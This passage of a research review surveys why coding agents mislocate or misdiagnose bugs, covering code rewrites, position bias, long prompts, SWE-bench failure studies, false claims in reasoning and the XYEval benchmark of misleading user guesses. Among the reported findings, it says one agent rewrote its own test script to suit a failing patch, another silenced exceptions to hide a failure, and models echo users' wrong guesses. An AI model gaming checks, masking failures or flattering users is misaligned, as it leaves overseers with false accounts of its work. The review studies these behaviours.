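Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared agents' runs on original and rewritten code in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. For each of 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, they ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. A program produced each version by applying three changes picked at random from 14 that preserve the code's behaviour, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement, renaming local variables or inserting dead code. Before using a version, the researchers checked that the task's tests still passed and failed as they had on the original.

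They tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), each in two agent programs and on both benchmarks. The average resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, but only six of the drops were too large to attribute to chance. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen, for example, lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in one agent program and 5.2 in the other.

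These losses are far smaller than 78%, but the two studies measure different things. An agent can search, run tests and recover from a wrong first guess, and the resolve rate counts only the final patch. The changes also targeted only about 7% of the source lines in a typical version, not counting new code. Chen and colleagues disguised repositories more thoroughly, partly to remove the benefit of memory, and saw resolve rates fall by 6.0 to 14.4 points. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, the cost of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified also rose in every combination, by up to 23.0%.

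Irrelevant code can divert an agent. Two of the 14 changes added code that has no effect but contains method names or strings from the bug report. In one trajectory, on a task from the Open Library project, Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the report, and several of the planted strings misled it. Agents often start with such a search, as Shi and colleagues saw in 30 of 40 trajectories, so leftover code that shares a word with the bug report could plausibly mislead them in ordinary projects too.

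Models can also blame code because it looks unusual. In a pytest task, a test failed after Kimi K2.5 edited the code. The agent attributed the failure to a log message that the researchers had split into two strings, decided that its own edit was fine, and submitted an incorrect patch. Other agents recognized the researchers' changes as artificial. MiniMax M2.5 found them in the latest commit of one repository and reverted them all before making its repair. Reverting the changes makes the measured losses smaller than if the agent had to work with the odd code.

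### Where the fault sits in the prompt

Haroon and colleagues planted faults in all four quarters of their programs. Of the faults that models located correctly, 60% were in the first quarter and 13% in the last. If position made no difference and the faults were spread evenly, each quarter would have had 25%. Miscounting lines could also explain part of this pattern, since a model is more likely to miscount further down a 250-line program.

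An earlier experiment avoids that problem because its models ranked named methods, not line numbers. *Order Matters!* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 501 Java faults from Defects4J and 207 Python faults from BugsInPy, a similar collection. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 received a failing test, its stack trace and a list of every method the test had executed, and had to rank the ten most suspicious methods. Only the order of the list changed between conditions.

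In the best order, the faulty method came first and the others followed in the order in which they call each other. The researchers measured how far other orders departed from this one with Kendall's tau:

```
τ = (C − D) / (C + D)
```

C is the number of pairs of methods that keep their original order, and D is the number of pairs that are reversed. A list of five methods has ten pairs. Reversing the whole list gives (0 − 10) / 10 = −1, while swapping only the first two methods gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. GPT-4o mini's results on the Java faults were:

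| Order of the methods | τ | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty method first | 1 | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Partly shuffled | 0.5 | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Random | 0 | about 21% | 33% |
| Reversed, faulty method last | −1 | 19.4% | 26.3% |

On the Python faults, Top-1 accuracy fell from about 33% when the faulty method came first to 2.6% when it came last. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on both collections.

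In the Java results, the model seems to favour whichever method comes first, with a much weaker preference among the rest. Most of the fall in Top-1 accuracy happens between the best order and the partly shuffled one, and a random order does hardly better than a reversed one. This is a narrower effect than the bias towards earlier methods that Rafi and colleagues describe. A programmer who doesn't know where the bug is can therefore usually expect accuracy close to 20%, not 57%. A programmer who pastes the function they suspect at the top may steer the model towards it, even without stating a guess.

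Chance and memory are unlikely to explain this effect. The researchers ran the experiment three times, and the number of faults found varied little. When they gave the methods new but meaningful names and showed the model the list in groups of up to 50 methods, the difference between the best and worst orders remained about 20 points. The effect also appears in short prompts. In the shortest quarter, which had six methods on average, Top-1 accuracy still fell from 79.0% to 44.0%.

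Smaller groups nearly removed the effect of method order. When the model received ten methods at a time and updated its ranking after each group, it ranked the faulty method first for 43.3% of the Java faults in the best order and 42.1% in the worst. With groups of 50, the figures had been 55.5% and 33.9%, so smaller groups improved results when the faulty method came late but worsened them when it came early. *SieveFL* (2026), a newer localization tool, uses a separate prompt for each method to avoid position bias.

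Nobody appears to have repeated the ordering experiment with models from 2026. Related work on newer models gives a mixed picture:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's place in the prompt. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. In multiple-choice tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to the position of the correct option when it reasoned at length before answering.
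- *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often chose the original in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw in 92.0% of cases.
- *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, found no significant position effect when models looked for vulnerabilities within single functions.

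Looking up a fact in a document is easier than finding a bug, so GPT-5.2's stable accuracy may not carry over to code. Comparing research designs is closer to debugging because the model has to notice a flaw that nobody points out. Opus 4.6 could detect most of the flaws, yet the order of the designs still affected its choice. It is therefore risky to assume that newer models no longer have this problem with code.

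### How much code the prompt contains

Models are more likely to pick the wrong method when the prompt is long. In the experiment by Rafi and colleagues, Top-1 accuracy fell from 79.0% for the shortest quarter of the prompts to 62.0% for the next quarter when the faulty method came first, and from 44.0% to 15.5% when it came last. But longer prompts also contain more methods, so random guessing would also be less accurate on them.

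Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested much longer prompts in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. For each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they filled a prompt of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with code from the task's repository. The prompt always included every file that the reference patch changes, so the model didn't have to search for those files, but it had to write the whole patch in a single answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7% of the tasks, and GPT-5-nano resolved none.

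As an agent, GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of the tasks. The agents' full trajectories generally stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, because an agent opens only some of the code. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by dividing a task into steps that each involve little text, not by reasoning over a lot of code at once. Failed trajectories were longer than successful ones, but the researchers acknowledge that harder bugs may take more steps.

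The 7% and 0% results are less informative about fault localization than they seem, because many of the patches were malformed. A patch in the standard format begins each change with the line numbers it applies to, and if these are wrong, the change may not apply at all. In one patch for the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5-nano wrote line numbers that didn't fit the length of the patch. A model could make this mistake even if it understood the bug. Other patches referred to files that didn't exist. An agent avoids much of this difficulty because it can edit files directly and see whether the edit worked.

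The study also reports no one-shot results for short prompts, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having only one attempt. Both models were small, and at least one stronger model did better on a similar test. Raju and colleagues cite LongSWE-bench, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22% of the tasks in a single attempt. More code doesn't always make a fault harder to find. In *SoK*, vulnerability detection seemed easier on longer functions, perhaps because they include more of the context a model needs.

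### Why surface features might mislead a model

Researchers have suggested that models attend unevenly to the prompt, rely too much on names and comments, and look for familiar kinds of bugs. The evidence is strongest for the reliance on names and comments.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. As the model processes each token, it gives every earlier token a numerical weight that determines how much that token contributes. Tokens near the start can therefore contribute to the processing of many more tokens than those near the end. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of attention favours early positions, and that models use information best at the beginning and end of a prompt.

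This could explain why models find faults near the top of a program more often. It fits less well with the results near the bottom, where accuracy should rise again but was lowest in both studies of code. Neither Haroon and colleagues nor Rafi and colleagues examined a model's internals, so their explanation based on attention is an interpretation of the models' answers.

Measuring the attention weights wouldn't show which features mislead the model either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that these weights show only correlations. To show that an attention head (one of the units that compute the weights) causes a behaviour, researchers have to alter it or switch it off and see what changes. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with code models and found that performance collapsed when it removed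 too many of the heads it had singled out. This shows that those heads matter, but the experiment didn't test bug finding.

A more precise method is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy internal values from one run into the other, and check which ones change the answer. With the N-Queens program, for example, they could copy values from the run with the original names into the run with the misleading names and see which ones restore the correct line. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) plans such experiments on code models with about seven billion parameters, but to study the code they generate rather than their debugging. No published work seems to have traced a misplaced bug to particular attention heads.

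Researchers can test how names and comments affect a model by changing them without changing what the program does. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in a function with similar names, placeholders such as `var0`, or names from an unrelated function. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or more misleading. The models' answers also tended to shift towards what the unrelated names suggested. For instance, a summary might describe the function the names came from, an error that unfamiliar code alone would not explain.

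In a control test, models had to infer a value's type from code that determined the type even without the name. Names mattered less there, which suggests that models rely on them most when the code is hard to interpret. But none of the tasks involved finding a bug, and the main models were from 2024 or earlier. Shen and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism inside the models.

The evidence on comments is more divided. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) gave repair models comments generated from the faulty code, as can easily happen when someone asks a tool to document a function that already has a bug. These comments described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended, and they could mislead the models. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a 100-sample test in which deliberately misleading comments had no significant effect on how frontier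 models judged the security of code. A test of that size could miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as Haroon and colleagues reported.

**Familiar kinds of bugs.** A model that has seen many bug fixes in training may flag code that resembles the bugs in them. Detection rates for planted faults fit this idea. In Python, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 85.8% of the swapped arithmetic operators but only 9.9% of the swapped Boolean operators. Paina and colleagues similarly found that agents report wrong arithmetic more often than missing branches. GPT-4o's second answer in the N-Queens example may be another instance, because programs of this kind often go wrong where they save a solution, such as by storing a reference to a board that later changes.

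All of these results have simpler explanations. Haroon and colleagues suggest that a misplaced `return` or a swapped arithmetic operator stands out in the text and has an obvious effect on the program. A wrong Boolean operator may matter only for certain inputs, and a model has to work out what the condition does to find the mistake. A direct test of the idea would put an unusual bug and correct code that resembles a common bug in the same program, and record which one the model marks as the bug.

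## Why do models misdiagnose a bug after reaching the right file?

Agents often open the file that contains the bug but fix the wrong thing. Some change the code where the symptom appears instead of the code that causes it, and others misunderstand what the existing code does. Trajectories can show which mistake an agent made, although its written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached a decision.

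### Twelve small bugs that no agent solved

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 14 language models with eight frameworks, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks. Twelve of these look easy, because the reference patch changes at most ten lines in a single file. Human reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for four of them and up to an hour for the other eight.

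Mehtiyev and Assunção then read what the best-performing agents had done on these twelve tasks. The agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In ten tasks, the researchers blame poor judgment about the program's architecture: the agent intervened at the wrong level or gave its change the wrong scope. In one of the other two, the agent dropped a correct fix partway through, and in the last it didn't know the right commands for the typesetting language TeX. Six of the ten architectural failures looked like this:

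| Task | What the agent changed | What the reference patch changes |
|---|---|---|
| django-11477 | The calling function | The function it calls |
| django-14792 | Code that uses a value | Code that produces the value |
| matplotlib-23476 | How figures are displayed | How figures are saved |
| sympy-20428 | Individual operations | The type system |
| django-15252 | Individual components | The code that coordinates them |
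| matplotlib-23299 | Added behaviour | Removes behaviour |

The Matplotlib task matplotlib-23476 is the easiest to follow. Each Matplotlib figure has a resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-resolution screen, such as that of an M1 Mac, the library deliberately doubles this number for display and keeps the original in a separate attribute, `_original_dpi`. The bug appears when a program saves a figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects, and then loads it again:

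1. The program creates a figure at 200 DPI, and Matplotlib doubles the value to 400 for the screen.
2. The method that prepares the figure for saving, `__getstate__`, stores 400 instead of 200.
3. When the program loads the figure, Matplotlib treats 400 as the original value and doubles it to 800.

Each further save and load doubles the value. The reference patch adds three lines to `__getstate__` that restore the original value before the figure is saved.

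The best agent spent 61 steps on this task. It opened `figure.py`, the file that contains `__getstate__`, and identified that the DPI kept doubling. It then edited four other files, all part of the display code, to prevent the doubling. The agent misjudged where the value became wrong. A DPI of 400 is correct while the figure is on the screen and becomes an error only when the program writes it into the saved copy.

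Some of the twelve failures may be due to faults in the benchmark. Of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's review of the benchmark, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the report didn't ask for. If the twelve tasks resemble those 138, about seven of them have a defect. The twelve also averaged 2.42 tests that failed before the repair and had to pass after it, compared with 1.24 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. An unusual but valid repair therefore had more chances to fail, although three of the twelve had only one such test. The Matplotlib case is still fairly convincing evidence of misdiagnosis, because the agent was trying to prevent something the library does on purpose.

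### Do newer agents solve them?

The best of the 19 agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 79.2% of the benchmark. R&D World (2026) compiled scores for newer models from the developers' own documents, and lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. A model that scores 95.0% fails 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 30 of the 55 that none of the 19 agents solved. It could still have failed all twelve of the small ones, because a total score doesn't show which tasks a model failed.

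A model that solves a task might not have diagnosed the bug any better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A newer model could similarly pass the Matplotlib task because it had seen the three-line fix in training.

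Snorkel AI's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) provides some evidence of progress on other tasks. It reports that Opus 5 solved 85% of the debugging tasks in a set written by experts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, solved 25%. Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing models, and it doesn't say how many debugging tasks the set contained. A pre-release version of GPT-5.6 solved only 5% of them, which is so far below its results elsewhere that the set may be small or unusual. The company also traced 77 of Opus 5's failures across all kinds of task to their causes. Faulty reasoning caused 27, the largest group, and mistakes in using tools caused eight.

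### Stopping where the error appears

The dose program from the beginning of this report crashes on line 10 because line 4 discards valid numbers. An error that appears away from its cause can also mislead agents in real projects. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, which examined 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At least one of three repair tools had failed each task, and all three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

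In sympy-12420, the program crashed in `radsimp.py` when it tried to read the first element of an empty tuple. The stack trace ended there, so the agent changed `radsimp.py` to handle the error. The fault was in `sqrtdenest.py`, which should have checked for an empty tuple before passing it on. SymPy's developers fixed the calling code, whereas in django-11477 Django's developers fixed the function being called. No rule about moving up or down the chain of calls would have worked for both bugs, so an agent has to determine which function was responsible for making sure the value was valid.

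Words in the bug report can send an agent to the wrong place, just as a stack trace can. The report for pylint-6386 described a problem with the short form of the "verbose" option. The agent searched the repository for "verbose" several times and edited `options.py`, which holds descriptions of the options. The bug was in three other files that process command-line arguments. In django-14034, the reporter used the class `MultiValueField` to show that Django wasn't enforcing required fields. The agent patched that class, but the developers' fix was in `boundfield.py`, a file the agent never explored. Misleading repair advice in a report can also misdirect an agent.

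Sometimes an agent finds the code involved in a failure but only hides the failure. In django-16938, a custom query that loads related records conflicted with an optimization that loads only each record's primary key. The agent wrapped the optimization in a block that catches and ignores every exception. Django would then skip the optimization whenever the conflict arose, but the conflict would remain. The agent's patch resembles making the dose program return 0 whenever its list is empty. The correct fix made the two parts of the query work together.

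Agents can misread the test feedback that should expose such mistakes. Liu and colleagues saw agents conclude that a repair had worked when the output hadn't changed or the test had plainly failed. In django-16454, the agent's first patch failed the agent's own test script. The agent then changed the script to suit the patch, reasoning that the new version would better match how people use Django.

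Liu and colleagues attribute roughly 65% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the software environment. In an example of missing knowledge, an agent working on django-11239 passed encryption settings to a PostgreSQL program as command-line arguments, although the program reads them from environment variables. The percentages are rough because annotators had to infer each cause from a trajectory. The tools studied resolved only 49% to 53% of the benchmark, so the balance may differ for current models.

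### Editing too early

An agent that edits early has less chance to look past the symptom. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that read more code before their first edit also resolved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across 19 agents. The agent built on Claude 3 Opus usually edited immediately and resolved 15.1% of the tasks, while an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit around the ninth step and resolved almost 80%.

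This correlation doesn't show that reading first causes better diagnoses, because the agents that waited to edit also tended to use stronger models. Older models had other weaknesses. In django-15863, which needed a one-line fix, GPT-4 found the right file but introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The agents also hardly varied their habits from task to task. They read about as much before a large repair as before a small one, so they didn't investigate difficult bugs for longer.

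The model seems to matter more than the framework around it. Two agents that used Opus 4.5 in different frameworks had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. If each had independently succeeded on about 79% of tasks, they would have agreed on only about 67%. Some tasks are hard for any agent, which raises agreement, but agents with the same framework and different models faced the same mix of easy and hard tasks and agreed on only 47% to 88% of them.

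### False beliefs about existing code

A patch can also be wrong because the agent believes something false about the program. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, 2026) looked for such beliefs in agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write in ordinary language before they answer or act. Developers of commercial models usually hide this text, so the researchers used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Of the 400 attempts, 212 resolved the task.

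The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna extract claims from the reasoning, each of which had to be true or false regardless of the agent's own edits. A statement about what a library function accepts would count, but a plan to edit a file would not. The 76,537 claims, about 191 per trajectory, covered only 18.5% of the text. In most of the rest, the agent was planning edits, navigating the repository or tracking progress.

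A separate agent, also based on GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked every claim against the original repository, the task description and the documentation of any libraries used. It could run code, but it didn't see the coding agent's patch, the reference patch or the test results. It judged 8,540 claims (11.2%) to be false and couldn't settle another 7.1%. Two researchers reviewed 896 of the claims marked false and agreed with the agent on 773 (86.3%). Applying that agreement rate to all the claims marked false gives an estimated error rate of 9.6%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody looked for false claims that the checking agent had missed.

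Error rates depended on the subject of the claim. The rates below come directly from the checking agent, so the figure to compare them with is 11.2%, not 9.6%.

| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| Whether a certain fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% |
| Where the existing code falls short | 2.3% | over 10% |

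An agent can usually read a requirement in the task description, but it has to infer how the existing code behaves, often after reading only part of it. When it makes a claim about a fix, it is predicting how code that doesn't exist yet will behave.

The last row is closest to fault localization because it includes claims about which code causes a bug. Agents make few such claims, but each depends on many other claims about how the code works. Suppose a diagnosis depends on five claims about existing code, each with a 13.5% chance of being false. If the errors were independent and the agent checked none of the claims, all five would be true 48% of the time.

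The false claims that the researchers confirmed by hand fell into four groups:

| What was wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misstates what something does or must do | 53.3% | JavaScript's `at()` returns 0 for the index NaN (it returns the first element) |
| It is too broad | 24.7% | All of a browser's site-specific workarounds use generated names (one has a fixed name) |
| It refers to something wrong or nonexistent | 11.3% | A setting is called `MaxConnIdleTime` (it is called `ConnMaxIdleTime`) |
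| It leaves something out | 10.7% | A database driver uses a library only for locking (it also uses it to set the version) |

Invented names are therefore a small part of the problem. An agent with access to the repository can look up a name, but looking up a function doesn't reveal everything it does. In the task flipt-492cc0b, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid Redis database settings. It wrote a `validate` method for those settings and claimed that the configuration loader would call it. The loader validates only top-level sections, so it never called the new method, and the program still accepted invalid settings. Everything the model mentioned existed, which makes this kind of mistake hard for a reviewer to spot.

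Some of these tasks require new behaviour rather than a bug fix. According to OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of feature changes in software projects. The error rates therefore reflect how well agents understand code they have to change, and the rates for bug reports alone could be different.

### Most false claims do no harm

A false claim somewhere in the reasoning barely predicts whether the patch will work. At least one appeared in 391 of the 400 trajectories, including 205 of the 212 that resolved their task (96.7%). Trajectories with a false claim succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for all trajectories. With about 191 claims per trajectory, even an agent that reasons well is very unlikely to avoid every mistake.

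The number of false claims in a trajectory helps only a little in predicting whether its patch will fail. Unresolved trajectories contained an average of 25.2 false claims, compared with 17.9 in resolved ones, mainly because they contained more claims of every kind. For each model, the share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher when the patch failed. On the 38 tasks that some models resolved and others didn't, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The two trajectories with the most false claims, 128 each, both resolved their tasks.

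Trajectory length is also a poor guide to whether an agent succeeded. All 19 agents studied by Mehtiyev and Assunção took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded, by 14% to 112%, but partly because they failed on harder tasks, which take more steps. When several agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 against 39.6).

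Many false claims are harmless because the agent corrects itself before it relies on them. In one task from the qutebrowser project, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, but dropped the assumption when one of its own checks failed. Other false claims are harmless because they concern code that the patch doesn't depend on. The claim about generated names in the table above, also from a qutebrowser task, was false for one existing workaround. The new workaround that the agent added did have a generated name, so the patch handled it correctly.

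Newer models make more false claims but still resolve more tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more false claims than DeepSeek-V3.2 because it made about twice as many claims overall, though a smaller share of them were false. Qwen3.8's error rate was 12.0%, up from 9.8% for Qwen3.6, but it also made many more claims about how the existing code behaves, a subject where mistakes are common. Even if Qwen3.8 had been wrong about each subject as often as Qwen3.6, this shift in subject would have raised its error rate to 11.7%.

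### Tracing incorrect patches to false claims

To find the claims that did matter, Wang and colleagues examined all 188 unresolved trajectories by hand. For each one, a researcher first wrote an edit that made the patch pass its tests and meet the requirements. The researcher then searched the whole chain of thought for false claims related to the defects in the patch. A claim counted if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect.

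Of the 188 trajectories, 127 (67.6%) contained at least one harmful claim, meaning a false claim directly linked to a defect. There were 182 harmful claims in total: 69 about the existing code, 61 about the requirements, 50 about the proposed fix and two about the shortcomings of the existing code. Claims about the requirements made up a third of the harmful claims but only about 16% of all false claims. The failed trajectories contained about 25 false claims with no direct link to a defect for every harmful one.

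DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash based one harmful claim on a guess in a task from the forum software NodeBB. The task was to reserve certain tags for privileged users. The model's reasoning about whether the tag comparison should be case-sensitive ended with "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type `LOCKED`, pass the check, and end up with the reserved tag `locked`.

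The researchers then tested the effect of correcting the agent. They replayed each trajectory until just before the agent submitted its patch, sent a message correcting one claim, and asked the agent to revise the patch. In one task from the automation tool Ansible, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had assumed that a failed check for any firewall rule must be followed by a check that the rule's chain exists. The correction was that this second check is needed only for user-defined chains. The agent then removed the check for built-in chains and resolved the task.

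Across the 182 corrections, the agent repaired the linked defect 162 times (89.0%) but resolved the task only 21 times (11.5%). The revised patches differed from the originals by a median of 13 lines, while the original patches had changed a median of 101 lines. The two newer models repaired the defect in every replay, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 77.0% of replays and sometimes resubmitted its patch unchanged.

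Most corrected patches still failed because they had other defects. In the 127 trajectories with harmful claims, fixing everything linked to those claims covered, on average, only 40.1% of the lines that the patch needed to change. Correcting all of a trajectory's harmful claims in one message resolved 22 of the 188 failed runs, which would raise the average resolve rate from 53.0% to 58.5%. In other cases, the tests didn't check the behaviour the agent had repaired. For instance, the tests for the NodeBB task never included a reserved tag in capital letters.

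*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a later revision of *SWE-bench Pro*, reports that 480 of the original tasks, or 66%, had flaws such as tests for behaviour that the instructions never mention. Its developers repaired 391 and discarded 89. Some of the 188 failed patches may therefore have been acceptable, and some of what the researchers counted as defects in the patches may have been differences from an unreasonable test.

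### What written reasoning leaves out

In 61 of the 188 failed trajectories, Wang and colleagues found no false claim linked to a defect. Some of these patches failed because of editing mistakes. In one task, Qwen3.6 wrote a patch by hand to add a new file and declared 77 lines in the patch when there were 81. The submitted file was cut short, so the program no longer built. In another task, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly planned to move a function to a new module, but it deleted the function from the old module and never added it to the new one.

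A chain of thought may also misrepresent the calculations that determined the model's edit. For example, a model could choose a location because of a familiar name and then write a plausible technical reason for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite earlier work showing that written reasoning isn't always faithful to how a model reached its decision.

The researchers argue that the harmful claims caused the defects, because correcting a claim led the agent to change the relevant code and little else. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because whoever wrote each correction already knew what was wrong with the patch and gave the agent a fact it needed. That fact could have helped even if the false claim had played no part in the original decision. They don't describe a comparison in which they only asked the agent to check its patch again, so it's unclear how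 many defects the agents would have found without the correction.

Some claims about a fix also come so early that agents may not be reasoning from the code to the repair. In 30 to 49 of each model's 100 trajectories, the first tenth of the run already contained a claim about how a fix would work. In one task, Qwen3.6 stated its fix in step 1 of 63, before running any commands. That fix closely followed the wording of the requirements, so it may have been a reasonable place to start. But when an agent names a repair this early, its later reasoning may mostly carry out a decision it has already made.

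A confident explanation is weak evidence that the model has diagnosed the bug correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A programmer who reads only the final explanation of a patch may therefore see no sign of the model's doubt.

### Predicting what code does by reading it

Many of the false claims are wrong predictions of what code would do when run. Researchers test this ability separately by giving a model a program and an input and asking for the output, without letting the model run anything. CRUXEval, a well-known benchmark of this kind, has 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026). The model has to predict the output for a given input, or find an input that produces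 a given output. For the dose program, it might have to predict that "2;2.5" gives 2.0, or find an input that gives 3.0.

To find a bug, a model has to follow the steps that lead to the output as well as predict the output. In the dose program, it has to notice that line 5 runs only once for "2;2.5" and that the list then contains only one number. A model could correctly predict 2.0 and still wrongly say that line 5 runs twice. According to *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), a benchmark called REval tests whether a model can tell which lines run, what values the variables hold, which path the program takes and what it returns. It also checks whether the answers are consistent with one another.

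The same paper cites a test that found a similar gap on harder problems. Frontier models had to decide whether programs from a software verification competition would eventually stop. Their verdicts were nearly as good as those of specialized verification tools, but they often failed to produce a proof that a machine could check. The equivalent in debugging would be naming the right line without being able to explain how it causes the failure.

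Most of these benchmarks use short, self-contained programs, and models also locate bugs best in short programs. In a real repository, the result often depends on code in other files, as it did when DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that its `validate` method would run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* extends this kind of test to longer runs and intermediate states, and notes that researchers have benchmarked this ability less extensively than code generation.

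Some developers now train models to predict what code does when it runs. Meta trained its Code World Model partly on records of what the Python interpreter does at each step, so that the model would learn how a program's state changes during execution. An agent can often run the code instead of predicting the result, but it has to treat its prediction as uncertain enough to check.

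## What happens when the user is wrong about where the bug is?

Coding agents often follow a user's wrong guess about a bug, even when they could disprove it by running the code. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by adding a confident but false suggestion to each task. Five models lost between 9.2% and 20.5% of their score on SWE-bench Verified. A model with access to the correct fix wrote the suggestions to mislead, so the figures don't measure how much wrong guesses hurt results in programmers' everyday work.

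### How a guess can mislead a model

Suppose the author of the dose program asks a model for help:

> `mean_dose("2.5;3.5")` crashes with a division by zero. I think the bug is in `mean_dose`, because it doesn't handle an empty list. Can you fix it?

The first sentence describes the failure accurately. The second is a *misleading suggestion*, a plausible but wrong statement about where or what the fault is. It names `mean_dose`, but the fault is on line 4, in `parse_doses`. A model might then edit `mean_dose` for any of several reasons.

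One reason a model may accept a user's wrong guess about a bug's location is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) summarizes earlier research on assistants whose training relied on people's ratings of their answers. These assistants often sided with whatever opinion the user had expressed, accepted poor arguments, and dropped correct answers when the user objected. Training can encourage this because human ratings sometimes reward agreement.

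Another explanation is *anchoring*, in which the first piece of information has too much influence on later judgments. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which people saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 65 guessed 45%, and those who saw 10 guessed 25%. An anchored model would start its search at `mean_dose` and stay close to it. Anchoring can happen even if the model isn't trying to please the user, and a stack trace or a misleading function name can have the same effect.

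*Framing* means that the same facts lead to different decisions depending on how someone presents them. "Why does `mean_dose` divide by zero?" and "Why can't the program average 2.5 and 3.5?" describe the same crash, but the first directs attention to the division and the second to the input.

All three can produce the same wrong patch, so counting failed repairs alone can't distinguish them. *XYEval* is named after the XY problem, programmers' term for the broader pattern of asking about an attempted solution, X, instead of the actual problem, Y.

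### How *XYEval* produces a wrong guess

Wu and colleagues turned six existing benchmarks into tests of how models respond to bad advice. Three involve programming: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The other three cover customer service, the use of online tools, and difficult academic questions.

Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions for the two SWE-bench collections. It received the bug report, the reference patch and the tests that a correct repair must pass, and it could explore the repository. It had to propose a wrong file, a wrong change or a wrong root cause, so that an agent following the advice would still fail some of the tests. Each suggestion had to begin with "I think" and avoid words like "maybe". The suggestions were never orders, so the original task and its correct solution remained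 valid.

In one of the tasks, django-11099, Django wrongly accepts usernames that end in a line break because of a fault in the validators, the code that checks usernames. The false suggestion was that the login forms weren't cleaning their input and should strip the line break, and that the validators were working as designed.

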